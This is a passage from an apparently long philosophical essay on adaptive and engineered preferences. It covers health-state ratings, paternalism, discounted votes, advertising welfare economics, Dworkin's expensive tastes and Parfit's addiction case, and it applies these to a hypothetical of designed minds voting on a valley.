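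This approach counts adaptation whenever it makes life feel better, whatever caused it, so Amartya Sen's objection to measuring well-being by contentment applies. Economists also object that people who report feelings don't have to give anything up, and that it's unclear whether different people's reports are comparable. Kahneman took a broader view in a lecture the same year, which OHE's *QALYs versus Experience* (2008) summarises. He saw reasonable grounds for measuring both kinds of utility, and the values of both patients and the public, and said that no single measure was enough.

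Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that patients' ratings are more accurate because patients usually know more about their condition. They reject the common argument that taxpayers should provide the ratings because they pay for care. Paying may be a reason for taxpayers to decide how much to spend on blindness, but it doesn't show that they know what being blind is like.

Another argument for using the public's ratings instead of patients' is that patients have an interest in the result. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often rate their health states higher than the public does, which makes cures look less valuable and so works against patients' interests. This reply is weaker for life-extending treatments, since a patient hoping for one benefits from a high rating.

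### What agencies do

Most agencies have favoured the public's ratings over patients'. Brazier and colleagues reported in 2017 that the official guidelines in England and Wales, Scotland, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Australia and Canada preferred the public's ratings of described health states, although Scotland, Australia and Canada also accepted people's ratings of their own health. Sweden preferred ratings from people who had the condition. Helgesson and colleagues described the English and Swedish rules the same way in 2020.

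In 1996 an American expert panel recommended using the public's preferences, and asked for a representative sample of "fully informed members of the community". The preferences of such people would be close to Harsanyi's true preferences, but most surveys give people only a short description of each health state. Some researchers have tried to inform people better. In one study, members of the public rated rheumatoid arthritis higher after listening to recordings of people with the condition describing how they had adapted. In another, fifteen people rated 41 health states five times over six months, and their ratings didn't change significantly after they had a chance to discuss the states.

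Brazier and colleagues favour using ratings from a better-informed public, but they admit that it is hard to prove someone is better informed. Researchers usually count it as a success when the public's ratings move closer to patients' ratings. But if patients' ratings are the standard, it isn't obvious why an agency shouldn't use them directly. An agency that considers some forms of adaptation regrettable could answer that it wants the public to learn about patients' new skills without adopting their lowered expectations.

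### Distorted preferences in cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis measures preferences in money. The analyst estimates what the people who gain from a policy would pay for it and subtracts what the people who lose would accept as compensation.

The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner call a preference *distorted* if satisfying it doesn't make its holder better off. They discuss preferences that are uninformed, adaptive, objectively bad or unconnected with the person's own interests, and think government agencies should sometimes adjust their calculations to allow for them. For example, an agency valuing safer drinking water might find that residents would pay almost nothing because they have never heard of the chemical in their pipes. It could instead use the amount that informed people with similar incomes would pay. This combines two of the substitutes, since the agency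 estimates the residents' true preferences from other people's manifest ones.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a longer list of flaws, including overconfidence, inertia, conformity and bias towards the status quo. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* quotes him recommending that analysts remove such distortions where they can and try to measure expected benefit directly.

It can be hard to say which preference is the distorted one. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same final outcomes, but the sellers' median value was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Suppose walkers value a footpath in the same two ways, and closing it would bring a landowner $5 per walker. Closing the path produces a net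 gain of $1.88 per walker if the analyst uses $3.12, and a net loss of $2.12 if she uses $7.12. Under the usual rule about compensating losers, she would use the higher figure, but that figure could be the result of status quo bias.

### Whether a thief's gain counts

Economists have also disagreed about whether to exclude gains from crime. In his 1968 analysis, Gary Becker subtracted the offender's gain from the harm to the victim. In 1970 George Stigler asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on what a criminal gains from murder or rape.

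Theft is a harder case. Suppose a thief steals a television that is worth £300 to its owner and £200 to the thief. The net loss is £100 if the thief's gain counts and £300 if it doesn't. A programme of better locks that costs £250 for each theft it prevents is worthwhile only if the analyst ignores the thief's gain.

Harsanyi's filter doesn't settle whether to count the thief's gain, because he may want a television for the same reasons as anyone else and bear the owner no ill will. The objection is to how he got it. An analyst who ignores his gain for that reason is relying on property law, which works well enough when the question is about locks. But if the landowner closes the footpath, people who keep walking there become trespassers. An analyst who then ignored their enjoyment couldn't use the calculation to decide whether the closure should have been legal.

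Analysts who ignore the thief's gain still count harm to him. If a proposed lock could electrocute him, his death would be a cost.

### Is there a rational person inside?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists who correct people's choices often have no true preference to find. Their main example is a cafeteria described by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, where customers tend to take whatever food is at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want the manager to arrange the food so that customers do better by their own judgment, which they take to be what the customers would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control.

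Infante and colleagues imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cream cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited knowledge, intelligence and willpower. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not establish which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front. Joe's choices would then depend on the display even if he reasoned perfectly, and the manager would have no hidden preference to satisfy.

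Infante and colleagues conclude that economists have been picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Psychologists have no account of how this inner agent would reason, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think it exists. They allow that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell identical energy, it is reasonable to assume that customers want the cheapest tariff, even though many choose a more expensive one.

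Someone who wants to make her preferences consistent may have more than one way to do it. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first is between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $500,000 and a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Savage did too, although his own theory of rational choice ruled out this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $500,000 removed from both options. He decided that his preference in the second was the mistake, but he could have restored consistency just as well by changing his preference in the first.

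Infante and colleagues don't object to making inconsistent preferences consistent for practical purposes. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. She can adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, much as a statistician might assign a single address to someone with two homes. But she shouldn't claim that the patient held the adjusted preferences all along.

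Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one. Her other attitudes show that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking, but they maintained their criticism and offered further counterexamples.

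In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2022) thinks the argument stalled because defenders had never said what a corrected preference was. He suggests defining a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her beliefs, intentions and preferences were all consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition doesn't depend on how she reasons, so it requires no inner agent. In Hausman's example, the woman intends to stay healthy and believes that this means choosing fruit, which conflicts with her intention to eat cake. Replacing that one intention makes her consistent.

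Beck recognises that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to the actual one. The woman might become just as consistent by giving up her intention to stay healthy. He also has to explain why satisfying preferences she doesn't actually have would be good for her. He answers by treating preferences as evidence about what is good for people, an idea he takes from Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson. Such evidence can be useful even if it comes from an imagined version of the woman. The approach relies on widely shared beliefs about what makes life go well, and a belief that health is usually good for people could also be a reason to choose the version of her that eats fruit. The correction would then no longer come entirely from the woman herself, and Beck concedes that defenders who wanted to stay neutral about welfare may have to give up some of that neutrality.

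### A mind with nothing to recover

These substitutes don't help much with the twenty-one minds in the valley. The minds would still want to build after learning all the facts, so their true preference is the same as their manifest one. Beck's method starts from a person's actual attitudes and finds the closest consistent version of them, so it would change nothing if the designer had already made those attitudes consistent.

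The wish to build also didn't replace an earlier one. Officials can at least ask what the woman who eats last would have wanted if she had grown up in a fairer village, because the same child could have grown up there. But if the faction hadn't made the minds, they wouldn't have existed to wish for anything else. The designer could have given them a different wish about the valley, but nothing about the minds makes any of those alternatives more truly theirs.

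The town might learn from a list of capabilities that it shouldn't switch the minds off every winter, but it wouldn't learn what the minds should want for the valley. It could do what health agencies do and use other people's preferences, replacing the minds' votes with votes split in the same ratio as the original hundred. Twenty-one votes split sixty to forty come to 12.6 for leaving the valley wild and 8.4 for building. The totals would then be 72.6 to 48.4, still a ratio of sixty to forty, so the minds' own wish would have no more effect than if the town had deleted it.

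## When discounting a preference becomes paternalism

Officials act paternalistically when they replace a person's preference in order to benefit that person. The usual objection is that each person is the best judge of their own interests. Goodin considered this objection in the book that reprints *Laundering preferences* and concluded that it holds only some of the time.

### Is each person the best judge?

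Some people who raise the objection think nobody else can judge a person's interests, because only she has access to her own thoughts and feelings. Goodin replies that if this were true, nobody could act on what she said about her interests either. If she says "I want a bus stop here", she is making a demand that a council can meet without knowing why, but if she says a bus stop is in her interests, she is giving a reason, and the council has to work out what the stop would do for her. If it can do that after she speaks, it could often have done so before. For example, anyone who knows how much hiking matters to a man can conclude that access to open country is in his interests.

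Others say that a person should decide for herself because she alone will suffer from a mistake. Goodin accepts this for goods that depend on the person's own view of them. John Locke, for instance, argued that forcing people to worship can't save their souls, because only sincere belief can. But many mistakes hurt other people too, as when a driver misjudges the gap while overtaking and injures the people in an oncoming car.

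A third argument is that a person who decides for herself has only herself to blame. Goodin cites psychological research in which people chose a worse outcome to avoid responsibility for a bad one, so making people responsible can distort their judgment. He adds that respect for autonomy may be a reason to let people judge their own interests, but not a reason to make them do so.

That leaves the modest claim that people usually judge their own interests better than anyone else does. Goodin thinks this claim tends to fail in three kinds of case, which he labels adaptive preferences, probabilities and the further future.

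Goodin's adaptive preferences come from weakness of will, not deprivation. A man who keeps giving up on swimming lessons may decide he never cared about swimming. An official has no such failure to explain away. Goodin also thinks a smoker's failed attempts to quit are better evidence of what he wants than his continued smoking.

People are also bad at applying probabilities to themselves. A house with a 1 percent chance of flooding each year has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flooding at least once in thirty years, but its owner may still think it will never flood. An official responsible for 10,000 such houses expects about a hundred of them to flood each year.

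People find it hard to identify with the pensioners they will become. Officials work for institutions that will outlast them, so Goodin expects them to plan further ahead.

### Are officials better placed?

Goodin shows that officials escape three sources of error, but they have others of their own. A minister who faces an election in two years may plan less far ahead than a young mother. An official whose department failed to bring water to a village has a motive to explain the failure away by believing that the villagers don't mind.

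An official may also know the flood risk without knowing whether the owner would accept it to stay near his elderly father. The official could tell him the figures and let him choose. This wouldn't always work, since some people who know the odds still believe they are the exception, but when it did, it would correct the mistake without overriding anyone.

The argument is weakest for the woman who eats last. Well-fed officials have no reason to talk themselves out of wanting food, so they may see her hunger more clearly than she does. But she knows what her husband's family would do if she took an equal share.

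Goodin again relies on later elections to keep officials honest. This check works better for smokers than for deprived people. A smoker who has quit may thank the minister who raised the tobacco tax, while villagers who have learned to expect no clean water may never punish the officials who failed to supply it.

A fixed filter inside an aggregation rule would lack even this check, because no official decides each case, so voters have nobody to remove. The filter might also apply to the vote on whether to keep it. Suppose a country counts the votes of sixty deprived citizens at half weight and those of forty others in full. If the sixty vote to abolish the filter and the forty vote to keep it, the filter survives by forty to thirty. Goodin's argument therefore gives much less support to a permanent discount than to officials who can override some choices and lose their jobs for it.

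### Contentment that nobody believes

People often suspect that disabled people are only making the best of things. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) discusses the tendency to dismiss what disabled people say about their well-being, and quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes on the "common sense" behind it. Most people think it is obviously worse to be disabled than not to be. But in the 1950s most people thought the same about being gay, and Barnes suggests that Europeans in the 1200s probably thought it about being female.

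The comparison shows that an official needs a reason beyond the majority's opinion to treat a wheelchair user's contentment as adaptation, though it doesn't prove that the majority is wrong about disability. If his only reason is that most people would hate to use a wheelchair, he is using their opinion to dismiss the evidence against it.

Barnes (2009) holds that disabled people are a legitimate minority group. Critics worry that if disability isn't a misfortune, causing it can't be wrong, but Barnes denies that her view would make it permissible to cause disability or withhold treatment for it.

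Wrongly judging a preference to be adaptive can change a collective decision. Suppose the ninety members of a charity, forty of whom use wheelchairs, vote on whether to spend a grant on ramps or on a treatment that might help some people walk.

| Members | Votes for ramps | Votes for treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 30 | 10 |
| Others | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 40 |
| Total if the charity discards contented wheelchair users' votes | 20 | 40 |

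The charity would have reversed the result by discarding the votes of the people who would use the ramps. Every wheelchair user whose vote still counted would favour treatment, so the charity could claim that they all agreed.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that "adaptive preference" can mean either a preference that is an unreliable guide to its holder's interests or one that is an unreliable guide to just policy. She regards both kinds as nonautonomous, but only the first as irrational. A man whose friends carry him up the library steps may say that he doesn't need a ramp. He may be right about his own life, but the council would be wrong to conclude that it owes nobody a ramp. The council can reject his preference as a basis for policy without questioning his ability to reason.

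### Terlazzo on two kinds of respect

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum proposed something very close to an input filter. She wrote that a habituated preference not to have an item on her list of capabilities "will not count in the social choice function", but an equally habituated preference to have it will. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this fails to respect the people whose preferences it excludes.

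Terlazzo separates two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's approach provides this, because it requires governments to offer opportunities but leaves people free to decline them, so someone with enough food may still fast for religious reasons. Secondary recognition respect means treating people as authorities on their own good, whose views might be true. Terlazzo thinks a state withholds this if it officially holds that some citizens don't understand what makes a life human, even if it never interferes with them. The state then divides its citizens into two classes according to whether it trusts their judgment about their own good.

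The filter also treats people who want the same thing unfairly. Suppose two women believe, after careful thought, that women shouldn't go to school. One went to school and the other grew up where girls couldn't. Nussbaum doesn't say whether the first woman's preference is adaptive. If it isn't, her preference counts and the second woman's doesn't. Terlazzo points out that the second woman can then have her view counted only by giving it up, because Nussbaum's approach treats her failure to value schooling as an effect of deprivation. If both preferences are adaptive, neither woman is an authority on her own good, however she came to her view.

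A right to schooling, which is an output filter, would prevent people from voting girls out of school, as a defender of Nussbaum might demand, while leaving every ballot intact. Terlazzo also allows that other duties may sometimes outweigh secondary recognition respect, and mentions the German state's duty after the Second World War to protect people whom neo-Nazis target.

She suggests instead treating a preference as adaptive if its holder would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting on it in better circumstances. Officials would then use a list like Nussbaum's to find the obstacles that keep people from thinking freely, not to grade their conclusions. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, develops this into a requirement on the options a person has had, not on the one she prefers. A woman could reject schooling autonomously, as long as she had valuable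 alternatives to consider.

Khader's definition also lets a person keep such a preference, but an observer can apply the definition by predicting what she would do in better conditions. Terlazzo's later account requires the preference to have survived reflection when better options were actually available. This involves less guesswork, but it treats a preference as adaptive if the person never had those options, even if she would have rejected them. Someone must also decide which options are valuable, so the account still relies on some of the judgments about a good life that Terlazzo objects to.

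### Who applies the label

Khader accepts the perfectionist judgment that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Her version of perfectionism is deliberative, meaning that the people concerned help work out what would benefit them. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this as a way for public institutions to intervene without denying people's agency, while pursuing those people's own deeply held desires for flourishing.

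In the village with the grain ration, an agency following Khader would bring the thirty women who support the household heads into the discussion and ask what they expect to happen if the ration changes. It might learn that they fear retaliation and want their own ration cards, which their votes didn't show. A woman may repeat in a meeting what her husband expects to hear, so the agency would have to meet some women privately. It would also have to accept that some might still support the household heads.

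Participation matters partly because outsiders tell the same story about very different women. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader quotes writers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa have trouble completing school because they can't make decisions about their own lives. She also quotes similar claims that girls in Vietnam can't imagine expressing their own opinions. She calls such claims a staple of storytelling about women in the global South. Officials who accept this story may overlook school fees or a dangerous road.

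*Adaptive Preferences*, a study in experimental philosophy, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. But on Baber's view, such a woman may only be making the best of bad options.

The label also gives power to whoever applies it, because it is hard to contest. Enoch may be right that when the woman who eats last approves of the practice, her approval is a symptom of oppression. But if officials misjudge a woman and treat her protests as a further symptom, she can't correct them by disagreeing, whereas a person accused of a factual mistake can at least point to the facts.

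### Evidence, consent and votes

Much of the dispute comes from treating a preference as having only one use. A preference can be evidence of what is good for its holder, it can give someone else permission to act, and it can count as a vote. Doubting a preference in one role doesn't automatically discredit it in the others.

Suppose a deaf man tells a social worker that his life is going well and that he doesn't want a hearing implant. If she puts this down to adaptation, she discounts his word on the subject he knows best, his own life. She also loses information, such as how much of his life takes place in sign language. She may have good reason to doubt him if he has never met anyone with an implant, but she can look for more evidence, including from him.

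In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. A girl who gives up university to raise her brothers may be making a mistake by her standards at eighteen but not by those she holds at fifty. An official who discounts her preference has to choose which of these judgments to trust. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* argues for starting from how a patient's preference makes sense within her own life instead of evaluating it in isolation.

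Consent is different because it changes what other people may do. Enoch explains this power through the value of autonomy, which he divides into nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means that a person's life follows her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the last word. Someone who stops a weak-willed friend from breaking a promise to himself may bring the friend's life closer to his commitments while taking the last word away from him.

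Suppose a woman from a strict religious family wants to enter a convent. If a court declares her consent void because of her upbringing, the convent may not admit her, and nobody else can take the vows for her, so she loses the power to make this choice. This doesn't mean that officials should accept every agreement without question. Mill opposed using state force against Mormon polygamy on the ground that the women had entered it voluntarily, and Enoch criticises him for not asking how their circumstances had shaped their will.

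Refusals need separate treatment, because doubting a patient's refusal doesn't give a surgeon permission to operate. *First among equals?* considers whether some autonomous preferences deserve more scrutiny than others. A doctor can apply more scrutiny by asking further questions and still accept the patient's answer.

A vote gives its holder a share of control over a decision that binds other people too. Suppose a town votes on a tobacco tax, and a man who has tried to quit smoking five times votes against it. His doctor may reasonably think the tax would make him better off. If the clerk halves his vote for that reason, the man loses half his say over a tax he will have to pay, and over what the town does with the money.

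The clerk would be wrong to discount the man's vote even if the doctor is right to doubt what he says about smoking, because his vote isn't testimony about his health. He may think the tax unfair to poor people, or he may distrust the council. Most voters are also mistaken about their own interests in some way, and a rule that discounted all such votes would need officials to look for mistakes. The doctor can use the man's medical records instead of his word, but nothing can replace the share of control he loses to his neighbours if the clerk halves his vote.

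Discounting would make more sense if votes were only evidence about a question with a right answer. Suppose an engineer judges correctly nine times in ten whether a bridge is safe, and three of her neighbours are each right six times in ten. They judge independently, and the bridge is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If all three neighbours disagree with the engineer, the odds that she is right are 9 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.7 to 1. A town that wanted only the right answer should follow her, but it could ask her for a report before the vote. Whether to pay for a new bridge would still be a question about everyone's money, and her expertise gives her no greater claim to decide it.

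### Discounts for other people's sake

A discount can wrong someone without being paternalistic. Suppose a council gives tenants half a vote on housing questions to protect the value of owners' houses. This isn't paternalism, because the council isn't trying to do the tenants any good. But it wrongs them by reducing their say on the questions that may matter most to them in order to benefit people who already have more.

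In the notation for the valley vote, setting a person's preference weight to one half on every question has the same result as setting her standing weight to one half, whatever officials call it. The tenants are an intermediate case because they keep a full vote on parks and street lighting but have unequal standing wherever housing is at stake. Hart's complaint that filters undercount people applies most strongly to a discount like this.

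A common rule bars a councillor who owns a field from voting on whether to allow building there. This also takes a vote away for other people's sake, but it applies to any councillor with the same conflict of interest, lasts for one decision, and implies nothing about whose opinions are worth hearing. The councillor can accept it because the same rule protects him from his colleagues' private interests.

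To respect the people it touches, a filter should meet these conditions, whether they grew up poor or somebody created them in order to win a vote:

- It has a stated purpose and affects only the role that the purpose concerns. Doubt about whether a preference is good for its holder isn't enough to void her consent or reduce her vote.
- It applies to the same fault in everyone, including people who have never lacked anything.
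- If the discount is for the holder's own good, she can have the preference counted in full without changing it, for instance by keeping it after she has had better options and time to consider them. If the discount is for other people's sake, officials have to show what it protects them from.
- The people it affects help to design it, can challenge its use in their own case, and can vote at full weight on whether to keep it.
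- It leaves them an equal say overall, and doesn't single out the questions on which they have most to lose.

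## Preferences made by others or cultivated on purpose: advertising and expensive tastes

Companies pay advertisers to make people want things, and some people deliberately acquire expensive tastes. These are the closest human precedents for engineered preferences. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much such wants should count and who should pay to satisfy them.

### Galbraith and the squirrel wheel

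Economists have usually justified producing more goods by pointing out that people want them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) objected in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that companies in rich countries create many of these wants. If a company makes both a breakfast cereal and the desire for it, the desire can't justify making the cereal.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Other people would have every reason to help him find these things. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith compared praising production for meeting such wants to applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that it turns by running.

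In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1998) thought society could have good reason to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins, as long as the process of satisfying them didn't also create them. That process can create wants without advertising, as when one person's new car makes a neighbour want one. He concluded that goods nobody would want without this process have zero urgency.

The economist Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in a 1961 article, which appears in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that production creates most wants, since the innate ones probably go no further than food, shelter and sex. But he called it a non sequitur to conclude, as Galbraith did, that such wants are unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools employ writers to give children a taste for literature. By Galbraith's reasoning, he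 argued, literature would be worthless.

Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. He thought no single producer could determine what a particular customer would want, because its competitors also try to shape people's wants and people learn a great deal from their neighbours. A 1964 study by the economist Lester Telser, described in Bagwell's *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (2003), provides some evidence for this. Telser found that among foods, soaps and cosmetics, market shares were less stable where companies advertised more. Advertisers may therefore have been offsetting one another's influence, though together they could still have persuaded people to buy more of these products.

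Some of the disagreement depends on what satisfying a want does for a person. Suppose a campaign gives a woman a new want of strength 5. If buying the product only relieves a dissatisfaction that the campaign caused, as in Galbraith's squirrel wheel, her welfare falls from 0 to −5 and then returns to 0. If the product gives her something new to enjoy, as in Hayek's example of novels, her welfare rises from 0 to 5.

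Even in the first pattern, the product is worth 5 to her once the campaign has reached her. Galbraith's zero is the combined value of the campaign and the product. It implies that the company deserves no credit, but it doesn't show that anyone should ignore the woman.

Hayek conceded that if producers really could determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". This matters for created minds because the valley faction can determine wants, which Hayek thought no advertiser could do. But his point about novels still applies, because a want can matter to its holder even if somebody else determined it completely.

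### Judging an advertisement by two sets of tastes

Advertising may change the tastes that an economist would use to judge it. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, therefore judged it twice, once by people's tastes before the advertising and once by their tastes after it. Each time, they used that one set of tastes to value what people bought both before and after the advertising.

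A small example illustrates the steps Bagwell sets out for a company with no competitors. Suppose the company sells a perfume that costs $4 a bottle to make. It charges $12 and sells eight bottles, and it would have to cut the price by $1 to sell each further bottle. An advertising campaign then raises what buyers will pay for each bottle by $4. The company's most profitable price is now $14, at which it sells ten bottles.

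The campaign costs the buyers $22, judged by their old tastes. They pay $2 more for each of the eight bottles they would have bought anyway, which comes to $16. They also lose $6 by buying two extra bottles at $14 each that are worth only $11 on average by those tastes.

The two extra bottles are worth $15 each on average by the buyers' new tastes, so the buyers gain $2 in total on them. They still pay $16 more for the other eight, so they lose $14 overall. The company's profit before campaign costs rises from $64 to $100.

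| | By the old tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | −$22 | −$14 |
| Company, before paying for the campaign | +$36 | +$36 |
| Total, before paying for the campaign | +$14 | +$22 |
| Total if the campaign costs $18 | −$4 | +$4 |
| Total if the campaign costs $30 | −$16 | −$8 |

The company would run either campaign, since it gains $36 from each. The $30 campaign does more harm than good by both the old tastes and the new ones. The $18 campaign is harmful by the old tastes but beneficial by the new ones.

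For a very small increase in advertising, the two standards give almost the same answer, because they differ only over the few extra bottles sold. By both standards, the company gains more than society whenever the price rises, and the difference is the price increase multiplied by the number of bottles people were already buying. That money moves from the buyers to the company without creating anything of value. Dixit and Norman concluded that a small amount of such advertising must be profitable to be socially worthwhile, but being profitable isn't enough.

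They also showed that a monopolist advertises too much. It keeps advertising until the last dollar it spends brings back exactly one dollar, but part of that return is extra money from existing sales. That last dollar therefore creates less than a dollar of value, and society would gain if the company advertised slightly less. This is true even if the economist accepts the tastes advertising created and counts the company's profits as a benefit. According to the summary of the 1976 working paper, also called *Advertising and Welfare* (Dixit and Norman 1976), the case for calling advertising excessive gets stronger when several companies compete.

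The argument assumes that advertising raises prices. Bagwell reports mixed evidence for this in markets with several companies, and advertising that tells people about prices can lower them. Shapiro (1980) objected, in a comment that shares the title *Advertising and Welfare* with Dixit and Norman's paper, that their result about post-advertising tastes fails when there is more than one consumer. Suppose a single bottle is for sale. Before an advertising campaign, Ann values it at $12 and Ben at $5, so Ann buys it. The campaign raises Ben's valuation to $15, and he buys it instead. Judged by the new tastes, moving the bottle from Ann to Ben is a gain of $3. Dixit and Norman miss gains like this because they assume the goods were already going to the people who would value them most after the campaign.

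### Treating the advertisement as a good

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1993 that advertising doesn't change tastes at all. In their model, which Bagwell summarises, a person's utility is

U = U(A, X, Y),

where A is the amount of advertising for a product, X is the amount of that product the person consumes and Y is everything else. The function stays the same throughout. Advertising raises the value of having more of the product, much as butter can make people want more bread. In the perfume example, a buyer might pay more because the bottle carries more prestige once other people have seen the advertisements.

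People can also dislike advertising, in which case the advertiser has to compensate them for seeing it. Becker and Murphy explain free television programmes this way.

If the campaign makes the perfume itself more valuable to its buyers, they gain $18 despite the higher price. Before the campaign, the eight bottles were worth $32 more to them than they paid, and afterwards the ten bottles are worth $50 more. The total gain before paying for the campaign is $54, but the company receives only $36 of it. The company would therefore refuse to run a campaign costing $40, even though the campaign would be worth having. A monopolist may then advertise too little. Becker and Murphy proved this for cases where people like the advertising and more of it doesn't raise the price.

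Both calculations use the same prices and sales. They differ by the extra $4 that buyers now see in each of the first eight bottles, or $32 in all. Dixit and Norman leave this out because each of their standards applies one set of tastes to both situations. The economists Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product, and that welfare calculations should include it.

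Sales figures can't show whether the extra $4 is a benefit. One buyer may pay it because she enjoys the glamour the advertisements gave the brand, and she could say so without embarrassment. Another may pay it because the advertisements led her to believe that the perfume lasts all day when it doesn't. In an earlier model of this kind, George Stigler and Becker allowed that advertising could make people believe "correctly or incorrectly" that they were getting more from a product. Using Harsanyi's true preferences would correct the second buyer's mistake but leave the first buyer's preference unchanged.

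### Louis and his expensive taste

Ronald Dworkin's 1981 article "What Is Equality? Part 1: Equality of Welfare" discusses people who create preferences in themselves. Dworkin asked whether a just society should make everyone equally well off, measured for example by enjoyment or by how far people's preferences are satisfied. In his example, a society has already achieved this when a man called Louis deliberately cultivates a taste that is expensive to satisfy. This is what Elster calls character planning, not adaptation. Louis is now worse off than everyone else unless he gets more money, so a society committed to equal welfare would have to give it to him.

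Suppose ten people share $1,000 a week, and each gets one unit of enjoyment from every $10. With $100 each, everyone has ten units. One of them, Louis, then learns to enjoy only fine wines and needs $20 for each unit. To make everyone's enjoyment equal again, the group has to give Louis about $182 and the others about $91 each, which leaves everybody with about 9.1 units. The other nine each lose about $9 a week because of a taste they had no part in forming.

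Louis has also lost enjoyment, so he can't have done this to enjoy himself more. Dworkin suggests that such a person must think a life with refined tastes is better in some other way. Louis is free to live like that on his own fair share of resources, but he can't demand that other people give up part of theirs. Dworkin used the case to argue against equality of welfare, because anyone who refuses Louis extra resources needs an idea of a fair share that doesn't depend on how much enjoyment people get from it. He proposed equalizing resources instead.

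The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen replied in 1989. They agreed that Louis had no claim to extra money, but thought this was because he had chosen his taste. Arneson argued that people should have equal *opportunity* for welfare. If Louis had the same prospects as everyone else and chose a path that made him harder to satisfy, society need not make up the difference.

Cohen distinguished tastes a person is responsible for from tastes that are bad luck. A person may be responsible for a taste because he could have avoided forming it or could get rid of it now. In Cohen's example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing through no choice of his own, and Cohen thought Paul had a claim to help.

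Dworkin answered that people don't normally regard their own enthusiasms as misfortunes. Paul presumably thinks photography is worth loving, so it would be odd for him to ask for compensation for loving it. Dworkin would treat a taste as a kind of handicap only if its holder wished he didn't have it, as with an unwanted craving. Cohen later replied that Paul could be glad to love photography and still think it bad luck that photography costs so much.

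The dispute matters for created minds because, unlike Louis, they didn't make their own wants. Cohen's reason for refusing Louis extra resources therefore doesn't apply to a mind that could neither have avoided its want nor get rid of it now. If the want were expensive, Cohen's principle would give the mind a claim to extra resources. Dworkin, by contrast, would have a mind that endorses its want meet the cost from its own fair share. But he would also need to say what a fair share is for someone whose maker chose both their tastes and the world they would live in.

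Neither side proposes taking away any of Louis's ordinary share. He still has his $100 and can spend it on wine. If the town votes on a wine tax, his vote counts as much as anyone else's. He loses only the extra money that equality of welfare would have given him. By the same reasoning, having a wish that was hard to satisfy would not give the new minds in the valley a special claim, but that is no reason to halve their votes.

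Parents may also cultivate an expensive taste in a child. Suppose a couple teach their son to need costly things in the hope of a larger family allowance. On Cohen's view, the boy isn't responsible for his taste and may deserve the money, so the parents' plan works. Refusing him would stop the plan but penalize him for what his parents did. The town could instead give the boy what he needs and recover the money from the parents.

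### Parfit's lifelong supply

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which someone creates a desire in order to satisfy it. The passage appears in the online essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. The injections bring no pleasure, and Parfit will give you all the drug you need. Otherwise your life will go on as before.

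Most people would refuse, but some theories imply that they would be better off if they accepted. Parfit calls these theories Summative, because they measure how well a life goes by adding up the desires fulfilled in it and subtracting those that are not. Suppose your wish not to be an addict and your later regrets have a combined strength of 2,000. Each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and you satisfy it on 10,000 mornings. The total rises by 100,000 − 2,000 = 98,000, so on these theories the injection does you a great deal of good.

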